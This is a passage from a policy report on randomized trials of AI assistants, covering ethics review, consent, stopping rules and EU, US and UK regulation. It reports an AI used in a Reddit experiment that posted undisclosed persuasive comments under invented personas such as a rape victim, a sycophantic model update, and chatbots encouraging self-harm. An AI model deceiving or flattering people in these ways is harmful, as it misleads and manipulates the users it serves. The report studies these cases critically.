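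Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, also warns that companies can withdraw voluntary access. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to monitor its platforms. A trial agreement would therefore have to guarantee access until the analysis was complete.

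The agreement would also have to guarantee researchers the right to publish, whatever the result. The company could have a fixed period to check for private or dangerous information, but no veto over the findings. The university researcher who proposed using phased rollouts told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publishing rights. Whether researchers can get such terms depends on their bargaining power, which is limited when the company supplies the model, the users and sometimes the funding.

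## Consent and ethics review

A chatbot company can usually run a randomized test on its users without asking anyone outside the company. A university researcher running the same test normally needs an ethics board's approval first, which can take from a few days to several months. The difference depends mostly on who runs and pays for the research, and much less on the risk to participants.

### What an ethics board decides

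The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Someone is a human subject if an investigator obtains information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or uses private information that identifies them.

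In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. It must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members can't review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge the study may produce, and that the choice of participants is fair. It also checks the plans for consent, privacy and, where appropriate, monitoring participants' safety.

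Ethics boards count only the risks that the research adds, so if participants would have used a chatbot anyway, the ordinary hazards of using it don't count against the trial. Boards are also supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. This leaves a gap in the review of misuse studies, because a board can check that novices are safe in a laboratory but isn't expected to judge whether the published results could help an attacker.

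Active Site filled this gap with a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. According to Hong and colleagues, this board assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but an ethics board would have had to exclude members with a conflict of interest.

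### How long approval takes

One of the three main routes through ethics review is exemption from most of the Common Rule. One exemption covers brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree in advance, if the data are anonymous, disclosure wouldn't hurt participants, or a board has checked the privacy protections. A one-hour trial in which adults fill in invented tax forms with one of two assistants would probably qualify, but a month of daily conversations to measure emotional dependence probably wouldn't, because it isn't brief and could have lasting effects.

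In an expedited review, one experienced reviewer can approve a study on behalf of the board. The study must belong to a listed category and involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more risk than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. Other studies go to the full board, where a majority of the members present at a meeting must approve them.

Full-board review is uncommon at some universities. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% were full-board, according to *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

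Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) lists the university's review times and national medians from the body that accredits review programmes. The table compares these with figures from the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* and UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time*. The last two come from medical schools, whose studies are often riskier than a chatbot trial. All figures are median calendar days from submission to approval, and ranges show how the median varied between months or quarters.

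| Institution and period | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited programmes, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University, Jul 2024–Mar 2025 | 9–13 | 17–23 | 14–39 |
| University of Michigan, behavioural board, year to Jun 2025 | 11 | 33 | 55 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | – | 62 | 59 |
| UT Southwestern, Dec 2023–Dec 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |

Researchers account for part of this time. The Michigan figures, for example, include the days researchers spend making changes the board asks for. Review times also vary from year to year. Michigan's behavioural board typically took 18 days to complete an expedited review one year and 33 the next. Its full reviews averaged 158 days in the year to June 2022.

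An exempt study could get approval within a three-week pre-release window, but it would then have little time to run. A full review can take as long as the typical 50-day gap between OpenAI's frontier releases, so a team that needs one has to apply before the model exists.

### Why the same experiment may need approval only at a university

A professor with a federal grant who wants to randomly assign 3,000 people to an old or a new AI assistant for a month needs a review board's approval or, if the study qualifies, a decision that it is exempt. An AI company running the same test needs neither, because the Common Rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. The company could also argue that the test is designed only to choose its next product, not to produce generalizable knowledge. That argument is weaker if the company plans to publish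 the result as science.

Many universities also require ethics review of research that has no federal funding, and journals often ask for proof of that review. The Food and Drug Administration has its own requirements for trials of medical products, including privately funded ones, and Maryland applies the federal protections to research in the state regardless of who funds it.

No general EU law requires an ethics committee to approve behavioural experiments. EU law does require ethics review for trials of medicines and many studies of medical devices, while national laws, universities and funders set most other requirements. Both companies and universities must follow the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a legal basis for using personal data and has stricter conditions for health data. Consent is only one possible basis. The AI Act adds consent rules for some real-world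 tests of high-risk systems.

The United Kingdom has similar data protection law. Medicines trials, research that recruits patients through the National Health Service, and most intrusive research on adults who can't consent for themselves need approval from a recognised committee. University policy covers most other academic studies. A company that compares two versions of an ordinary chatbot generally needs no ethics approval in either place.

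### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to learn whether emotions spread through a social network. Some saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that emotions do spread this way. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains that people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts.

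The two main objections to Facebook's experiment were that users had agreed only to the company's standard terms, and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Two authors had ties to Cornell University, but its ethics board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

The journal soon published an expression of concern, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that the Common Rule did not prevent the researchers from using the data, but that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook announced an internal review process for research later that year.

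The measured effects were tiny, so the experiment probably did little harm to most users. But Facebook didn't know that beforehand, and it had no way to identify users who were already depressed and give them extra protection. The case also shows how a partnership can avoid review. If a company collects all the data and academics only help design and analyse the study, the university's board may decide it has nothing to approve.

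### The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had an ethics review for their study of whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*.

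The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, the model received only the post. In the second, it also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had persuaded people in the forum before. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The forum's moderators later found that some of the AI accounts had used invented personal histories, such as being a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

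According to The Decoder, the instructions to the model also falsely stated that users had given informed consent, and added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before, and that the chatbot experiment was one of the project's four studies. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a university spokesperson says the committee called the chatbot study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) confirms that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

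The moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee. Ethics approval gives participants little protection if researchers can change the treatment afterwards.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university initially stood by its approval, as Retraction Watch reported, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies.

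A US board can waive consent only if the study involves minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver, and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. The Zurich committee judged the risks to be minimal, but it is harder to show that the study couldn't practicably go ahead without a waiver. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness by copying posts from the same forum and showing recruited raters the AI's replies. That method is less realistic because the raters didn't hold the opinions being challenged, but researchers could recruit volunteers who do and tell them in advance that some replies might come from AI, without saying which ones.

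### Is an untested release also an experiment?

People may object to an experiment even when they don't object to what is being tested. Michelle Meyer and colleagues examined this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a tube into a patient's vein. The director could print the precautions on every doctor's badge, hang them on a poster in every procedure room, or randomly assign patients to one method or the other and then adopt whichever saves more lives. Participants were more likely to object to the experiment than to either method.

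Some researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people judge a company's experiment about as acceptable as its worst arm, so participants may be objecting to that arm rather than to the experiment. In 2020, Patrick Heck, Meyer and others addressed this doubt by asking the same participants to rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. The aversion seems real, at least for some people and scenarios, but it can't explain every protest. Many Facebook users, for example, would presumably have objected if the company had hidden their friends' cheerful posts from everyone.

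Defenders of trials often argue that releasing an untested model to everyone is an experiment without a control group. This is a strong argument. If a new model causes harm, a full release exposes every user to it, and the company may never find out because it has nobody to compare them with. In a trial, half the participants avoid the new model, and the company has a better chance of noticing any harm. OpenAI released its sycophantic update of April 2025 after a test that didn't measure sycophancy, and no ethics board had to approve either the test or the release.

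But the argument only works if each arm is something the company could reasonably give to everyone. Facebook hid posts to influence emotions, and the Zurich team's accounts posed as people. Nobody would have experienced either treatment without the research. An ordinary release also usually leaves users some choice, because they may know the model has changed and can stop using it or try another. Participants in a secret trial can't refuse a condition they don't know about.

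For adults, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out are probably enough when a company compares two versions that it would be willing to release. People should be able to opt out before assignment, so that opting out doesn't make the groups differ. Explicit consent is appropriate if researchers expect one arm to be harmful, hide the fact that people are talking to a machine, or collect sensitive information that the company wouldn't otherwise collect. There is also reason to review risky releases more carefully, because making trials easier to run doesn't help users when a company releases a model without one.

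### When one arm may be worse

In medicine, equipoise means genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. It makes random assignment easier to justify, because nobody is knowingly giving a participant the worse option. A comparison between two successive AI models often meets this condition, even if the developer advertises the new one as better. The new model may be better at programming but make people more dependent on it, so researchers need to consider the uncertainty about each important outcome.

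Trials of suspected harms are harder to justify. Researchers who assign people to a flattering assistant for three weeks already have evidence that flattery can impair judgement, so they can't claim to be neutral about which arm is better for participants. They have to show that the likely harm is small and reversible, and that a shorter study wouldn't answer the question. Participants can consent to this if they know the risks. The researchers may keep the exact assignment secret until the end and then explain it.

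Equipoise matters less in misuse trials because neither arm is likely to be better for a novice who is paid to practise harmless laboratory techniques. The main risks are laboratory accidents and later misuse of what participants or readers learn.

### Taking away a tool people rely on

A control group without AI was easy to justify when few people used AI. Now, researchers may be asking participants to give up a tool they need to earn a living or, if they are blind, one that describes their surroundings. Since the trial causes this loss, an ethics board has to count it as a risk of the research.

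Giving the control group an older model, as METR did in its pilot, avoids most of the problem of withholding AI. If the trial needs a group without AI, researchers can keep it short, compensate people for the extra work and allow exceptions for disability or emergencies. Participants also need to be able to leave without losing what they have earned. In the Active Site trial, people who withdrew kept their pay for the time they had spent, although there was a bonus for finishing.

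The Common Rule requires researchers to minimize undue influence, and a large payment could persuade someone to give up AI even when doing so would seriously harm them. But low payments leave out the people who value AI most, as METR found with programmers. A review board could allow high pay for lost working time while excluding people for whom stopping would be dangerous. Researchers should then state that the result doesn't apply to the excluded people.

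Promising the control group access after the trial is fairer, but researchers who want to follow people for a year would have to either keep the control group waiting or lose the comparison, as Alibaba did.

### Children and people in distress

The US exemption for brief, harmless interventions applies only to adults. For most non-exempt studies with children, researchers need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. A separate exemption for normal teaching practices can cover children, so a comparison of two classroom methods may qualify if it is unlikely to harm their learning. A chatbot that talks to pupils about their private lives probably would not count as a normal teaching practice.

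Leaving children out of a trial makes it easier to approve but gives no evidence about them, even if the developer offers the product to teenagers. One compromise is to start with adults and then recruit teenagers in small groups, with closer supervision and an early check for harm. This protects the first participants but would rarely produce a result before release.

Even trials that recruit ordinary users will include some people in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so researchers running a trial with 3,120 ordinary users should expect about two such people each week. They need to decide beforehand who will respond, how quickly, and when they will break confidentiality to get help. They should also tell participants whether anyone is reading their conversations, because people may assume that a researcher will notice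 a crisis.

Excluding people with a history of mental illness reduces the immediate danger but leaves out those whom a harmful model might hurt most. Trials can include them more safely by recruiting through a clinic that already treats them, where a clinician can withdraw them from the trial.

### Private conversations

Research on existing records can be exempt in the United States if researchers can't readily identify anyone from the information they record and don't try to contact or re-identify people. Removing account names is rarely enough for chat logs to meet this standard, because a user who asks for help with a dispute at work may name their employer, describe an illness and paste in an email from a colleague.

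The text a participant shares with an AI model may include private information about a colleague who hasn't agreed to the study. If researchers can identify the colleague and study that information, the colleague may also count as a human subject. The participant's consent can't fully solve this problem, so researchers should collect less text and keep it no longer than they need.

Giving researchers only totals protects participants' privacy but hides scoring mistakes. If the scoring software misses distress that people describe indirectly, researchers won't discover this without reading some conversations. They could ask for separate consent to read a random sample, and let participants delete passages first. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the sample would be better for finding faults in the software than for estimating how common distress is.

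### Who can stop a trial

Ethics boards approve the plan for monitoring safety, but they don't usually analyse results as they come in. In large medical trials, an independent monitoring committee does this, as in the RECOVERY trial. An AI trial that could cause serious harm needs a similar committee of statisticians, clinicians and perhaps a specialist in AI safety. The developer should have no vote, and the contract should require it to stop or switch models when the committee says so.

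The evidence needed to stop for harm can reasonably be weaker than the evidence needed to stop for benefit. Suppose that halfway through a trial with 1,560 people per arm, eight people in the control arm and 20 in the new model's arm have had a serious crisis. The approximate test is

z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

The difference is 2.3 standard errors, which would exceed a limit of two for harm but not the limit of at least three that RECOVERY's committee used for benefit. With a limit of two, a single check would wrongly stop a harmless model about 2% of the time, and frequent checks would make this mistake more likely. Such mistakes may be acceptable if the old model remains available.

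A statistical rule isn't enough by itself. If someone attempts suicide after a conversation in which the model encouraged it, the committee should examine the case within hours or days instead of waiting for the next analysis.

If the committee overseeing a trial of a released model finds serious harm, it can protect the participants, but millions of other users may remain exposed. This problem is less common with new drugs, because an unapproved drug mostly reaches people inside trials. The protocol should therefore state when the committee must tell the developer, the regulator or the public. Consent forms may also need to promise to tell participants about important new findings that could affect their willingness to continue, so interim results can't always be kept secret.

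### One protocol, many models

Review could be much faster without being weaker if a board approved one master protocol before the first model arrived. The protocol would set out the tasks, participants, consent process, privacy protections, stopping rules and the conditions a new model must meet. For example, it could admit any text assistant that has passed named safety tests and handles data the same way. A model with a lifelike voice, long-term memory or access to people's bank accounts would need a new review, as would a plan to recruit teenagers.

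The Common Rule allows expedited review of minor changes to an approved study. At Indiana University, the median amendment took two to five days, though many amendments are simpler than adding a model. Mount Sinai's *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives a median of eight days for expedited changes and 42 for changes that went to the full board. Approval could therefore take about five weeks longer if a new model doesn't count as a minor change.

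A three-week window before release leaves two weeks for using the model, and even an eight-day wait for an amendment would cut that to six days. It would be better for the board to approve in advance the conditions for admitting a model. The team could then add a qualifying model immediately and send the board the evidence that it qualifies. The Active Site trial came close to this by defining its treatment as access to the current frontier models of three companies. The commercial board Advarra approved its protocol and all amendments.

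Researchers normally need approval before they change a study, but they can act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard. A team could therefore move people off a dangerous model the same day. Silent updates by the provider are harder to deal with, so the protocol should require the provider to report updates and should specify which ones pause the trial.

For federally supported research at several US institutions, the Common Rule already requires a single review board in most cases. This avoids contradictory demands from different boards, but each institution still has to accept the outside board's authority. That took a median of 35 days at Mount Sinai in early 2025, while monthly medians at UT Southwestern ranged from 9 to 45 days. A standing trial would need this acceptance only once per site, and could then submit most new models to the single board.

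Relying on one board also makes its mistakes more serious, especially if the developer pays the board and can switch to another. Fixed fees, a long contract and published reasons for each decision would reduce the pressure on the board to please the developer.

The US government may loosen the rules further. HHS is considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexibility for very small protocol changes, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. As of October, the department had not published the full wording of the new exemptions (Blizovsky, 2026, *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, in Hebrew). It acknowledges that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. A clear rule for replacing one model with a similar one would help AI trials more than a broad exemption,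 because the board would still have examined the risks, the consent process and the plan for stopping.

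## What regulators require and have proposed

No law now in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a developer to run a randomized trial before releasing a general-purpose AI assistant. The closest thing to a requirement is an EU code that lists human uplift studies as one method developers can use. Medical device rules sometimes require evidence from patients, but they usually don't cover general-purpose assistants.

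The laws and proposals differ on whether they call for evidence from people, whether researchers must assign those people at random, whether results are required before release, and who judges them.

### Europe's duty to evaluate the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. The strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

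Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The article does not mention human participants or random assignment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these requirements in place.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering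 recalls.

Signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, gives benchmarking, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples. A developer can therefore follow the Code without recruiting any participants. If a developer does run an uplift study, the Code requires scientific rigour but doesn't explicitly require random assignment. It would be hard to meet that standard of rigour by comparing people who chose their own group.

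Trials could become an expected part of compliance without a new law. If most leading developers ran them for biological risk, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could argue that benchmarks alone were no longer state of the art. That argument would be much harder to make about loneliness or lost skills, because the Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A developer would have to assess emotional dependence only if it identified it as a further systemic risk.

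Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, so a trial that informs this report has to meet the pre-release standard. The developer judges the evidence first. Independent outside evaluators usually must test the model too, but the Code makes an exception for developers that search early and still can't find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days (four weeks). A developer with a three-week pre-release window would therefore have to start looking before training ended.

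Another exception covers a new model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. This is a cautious form of the successor standard, because the developer can reuse old evidence only if the relevant capabilities haven't grown. New frontier models will rarely qualify, since greater capability is usually the reason for releasing them.

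The Code also requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The twice-yearly trials that METR's essay proposes would fit that schedule. But a developer that releases a frontier model every seven weeks will usually have replaced its most capable model before the first update is due.

### Testing high-risk systems on the public

Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act come closer to describing a trial, because they allow developers to test unreleased high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use, such as hiring, education or policing, so these articles cover a program that ranks job applicants but usually not a general-purpose chatbot.

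The Act leaves most research and testing before release unregulated. Tests in real-world conditions are an exception, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows. The developer must send a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants and length to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise silent approval. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

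A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Six months is long enough for an eight-week trial like Active Site's, and a year would let researchers look for slow effects on skills or relationships. The wait for approval is a greater obstacle than the time limit, because a developer that applied only when training ended could use up a three-week pre-release window before hearing back.

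Participants must give informed consent before they join. Article 61 requires the developer to tell them the test's purpose and expected length, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded. A narrow exception covers law enforcement tests that wouldn't work if the developer had to ask for consent. The developer doesn't have to tell participants which version they are using, so a blinded comparison seems possible if they know they could get either version.

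But the Act doesn't require a comparison. A developer could comply with both articles by giving its hiring program to one employer for six months and recording what happened. Without a control group, it would be hard to tell whether the program caused the results.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, widened this permission. Article 60 previously covered only a list of high-risk uses. It now also covers high-risk AI in many regulated products, including medical devices and toys. The time limit and consent rules did not change.

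A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products with their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. Countries that do so must set up a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. They must keep the time limit and the consent rules. They can drop the condition that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions, a condition that a self-driving car could hardly meet.

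Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the omnibus was published on 24 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* records that its expanded rules on real-world testing took effect on 2 August. The rules permit more trials but don't require developers to run them.

Another of the July amendments may be more useful for general-purpose assistants. It allows the AI Office to create a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new systems under supervision. The sandbox would cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and the Claude app. Sandbox projects can include tests with real users before release, under a plan that the developer and the AI Office agree on, so the sandbox would be well suited to a trial of a new assistant. But the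 AI Office doesn't have to create the sandbox, developers don't have to use it, and smaller companies would get priority.

After release, the provider of a high-risk system has to monitor how well it works. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use this guidance to recommend randomized comparisons, such as keeping some users on the old version, but the amended Act doesn't require it to.

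### State laws in California and New York

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

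SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain dangers, such as help with CBRN weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It would not cover small harms spread across many people, such as a model making millions of users slightly lonelier.

The law doesn't require trials with people, but developers must follow their own frameworks. If a framework commits a developer to an uplift trial before each major release, skipping one could cost the developer up to $1 million. The developer can remove that commitment, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that never committed to a trial only has to summarise the assessments it did.

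In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. Singer and colleagues argue that the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

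Checking would be especially important for trials, because a short summary can leave out a trial's weaknesses. A developer could accurately report that a trial as small as Active Site's found no significant uplift, but readers would need the sample size and margin of error to know how little that result ruled out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53, so it now relies mainly on disclosure too. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

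Another California law, SB 243, deals with harm to ordinary users of companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law also requires them to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. These figures could reveal a sudden change, but without a control group they would not show its cause. If referrals doubled after a new model came out, the model might be harming people, recognising distress better than the old one, or attracting more people already in crisis.

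### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Of the three, the MONITOR Act sets the clearest pre-release standard, and a regulator that can refuse approval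 could use that power to demand better evidence.

None of these central provisions specifies a randomized trial, but a regulator could still use one. For example, evaluators inside a company could in principle see the results of its A/B tests before release, including tests the company later abandoned. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about 11 frontier models in that time.

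### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence from patients before a company sells medical software. Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent from sources such as labels, advertisements and the company's public statements. Some software is exempt, including many programs for administration or general wellness.

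Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. One sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression, which makes it a medical device. The other sells a general assistant for writing, programming and everyday questions. That assistant usually isn't a device, even though some users will ask it about depression and get much the same answers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Device rules in the EU and the UK also depend on the maker's intended purpose.

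Companies can therefore release an assistant without the evidence that a medical product might need, even if many people use it for health advice. In the Oxford trial, people who used general-purpose models chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their normal sources. A developer selling a model specifically to diagnose illness would have to answer a regulator's questions about such a result.

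Most AI medical devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without new clinical data. But the FDA's rule for software that delivers behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders requires makers to provide clinical data that validate the therapy as the software delivers it. The rule doesn't specify random assignment, but companies have used it. Before the FDA cleared the depression app Rejoyn in 2024, a trial randomly assigned 386 adults to the app or a sham version.

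On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised at that point. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions available without a prescription or for children. The committee discussed benefits and risks, the evidence companies should provide before sale, and how to monitor products afterwards.

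The committee only gives advice, so the meeting did not create a new requirement. The meeting was also about products sold as treatment, so even if the FDA required a randomized trial for every therapy chatbot, that rule would not cover a general assistant simply because lonely or depressed people confided in it.

The FDA aims to review most applications based on equivalence within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Those 90 days alone are almost twice OpenAI's median gap between frontier releases.

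### Approving updates in advance

If every update needed another FDA review, a medical chatbot could fall several models behind. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

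The plan has three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. Second, it sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results an update must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The device must keep the same intended use.

In a hypothetical example, the maker of a depression chatbot expects to replace its underlying model with a newer version each year. Its plan allows only models from the same supplier, and the patients and course of therapy must stay the same. Each new version has to recognise at least 98% of messages about suicide in a fixed test set. Clinicians also compare its answers with the old version's without knowing which is which. If the new version passes, the company can introduce it and record the results; otherwise, patients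 stay on the old version.

This is a legal form of the successor standard. A trial of the first version supports the original approval, and quicker tests then justify later versions. This only works if those tests predict what happens to patients, which exam questions and simulated patients failed to do in the Oxford trial.

The company could add a randomized non-inferiority test to its plan, but each update could then require thousands of patients. Most manufacturers would presumably prefer tests without patients. When it approved the plan, the FDA would have to decide whether those tests were enough, possibly before the new model existed.

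Plans of this kind suit narrow products better than general ones. The FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a company would find it hard to justify a plan to install whichever model is best next year. A major change outside the plan still needs a new application. A regulator would also have to define "the same intended use" for a general-purpose assistant, which people use for almost anything.

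### British proposals to test chatbots like medicines or air fryers

The UK has no law that makes developers prove a frontier model safe before release. Its AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but only with developers' cooperation. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April 2026, the same minister said the government wanted regulators to oversee almost all AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, a hospital regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals, and nobody would have to license the underlying model.

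MPs have questioned whether this is enough. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. A minister pointed to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make unregulated chatbots follow rules on illegal content. Those powers don't require evidence about users' loneliness or dependence, or about the quality of a chatbot's advice.

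In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and argued that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. For some harms, that would be the developer, which is also the organisation best placed to run a large trial before release.

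In September 2026, the Commons business committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. One of its proposed questions was whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, or whether the law should require it (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

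The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of safety evidence before release. It treats this separately from the government's lack of legal powers to get access to models, have safety claims independently verified, and restrict or stop a release. The separation is useful because a trial result would achieve little if the developer could keep it secret or ignore it. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

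The report's summary recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It does not mention randomized trials, so a duty to provide safety evidence could lead to trials with people or to more benchmarks, depending on how Parliament and a future regulator defined the duty.

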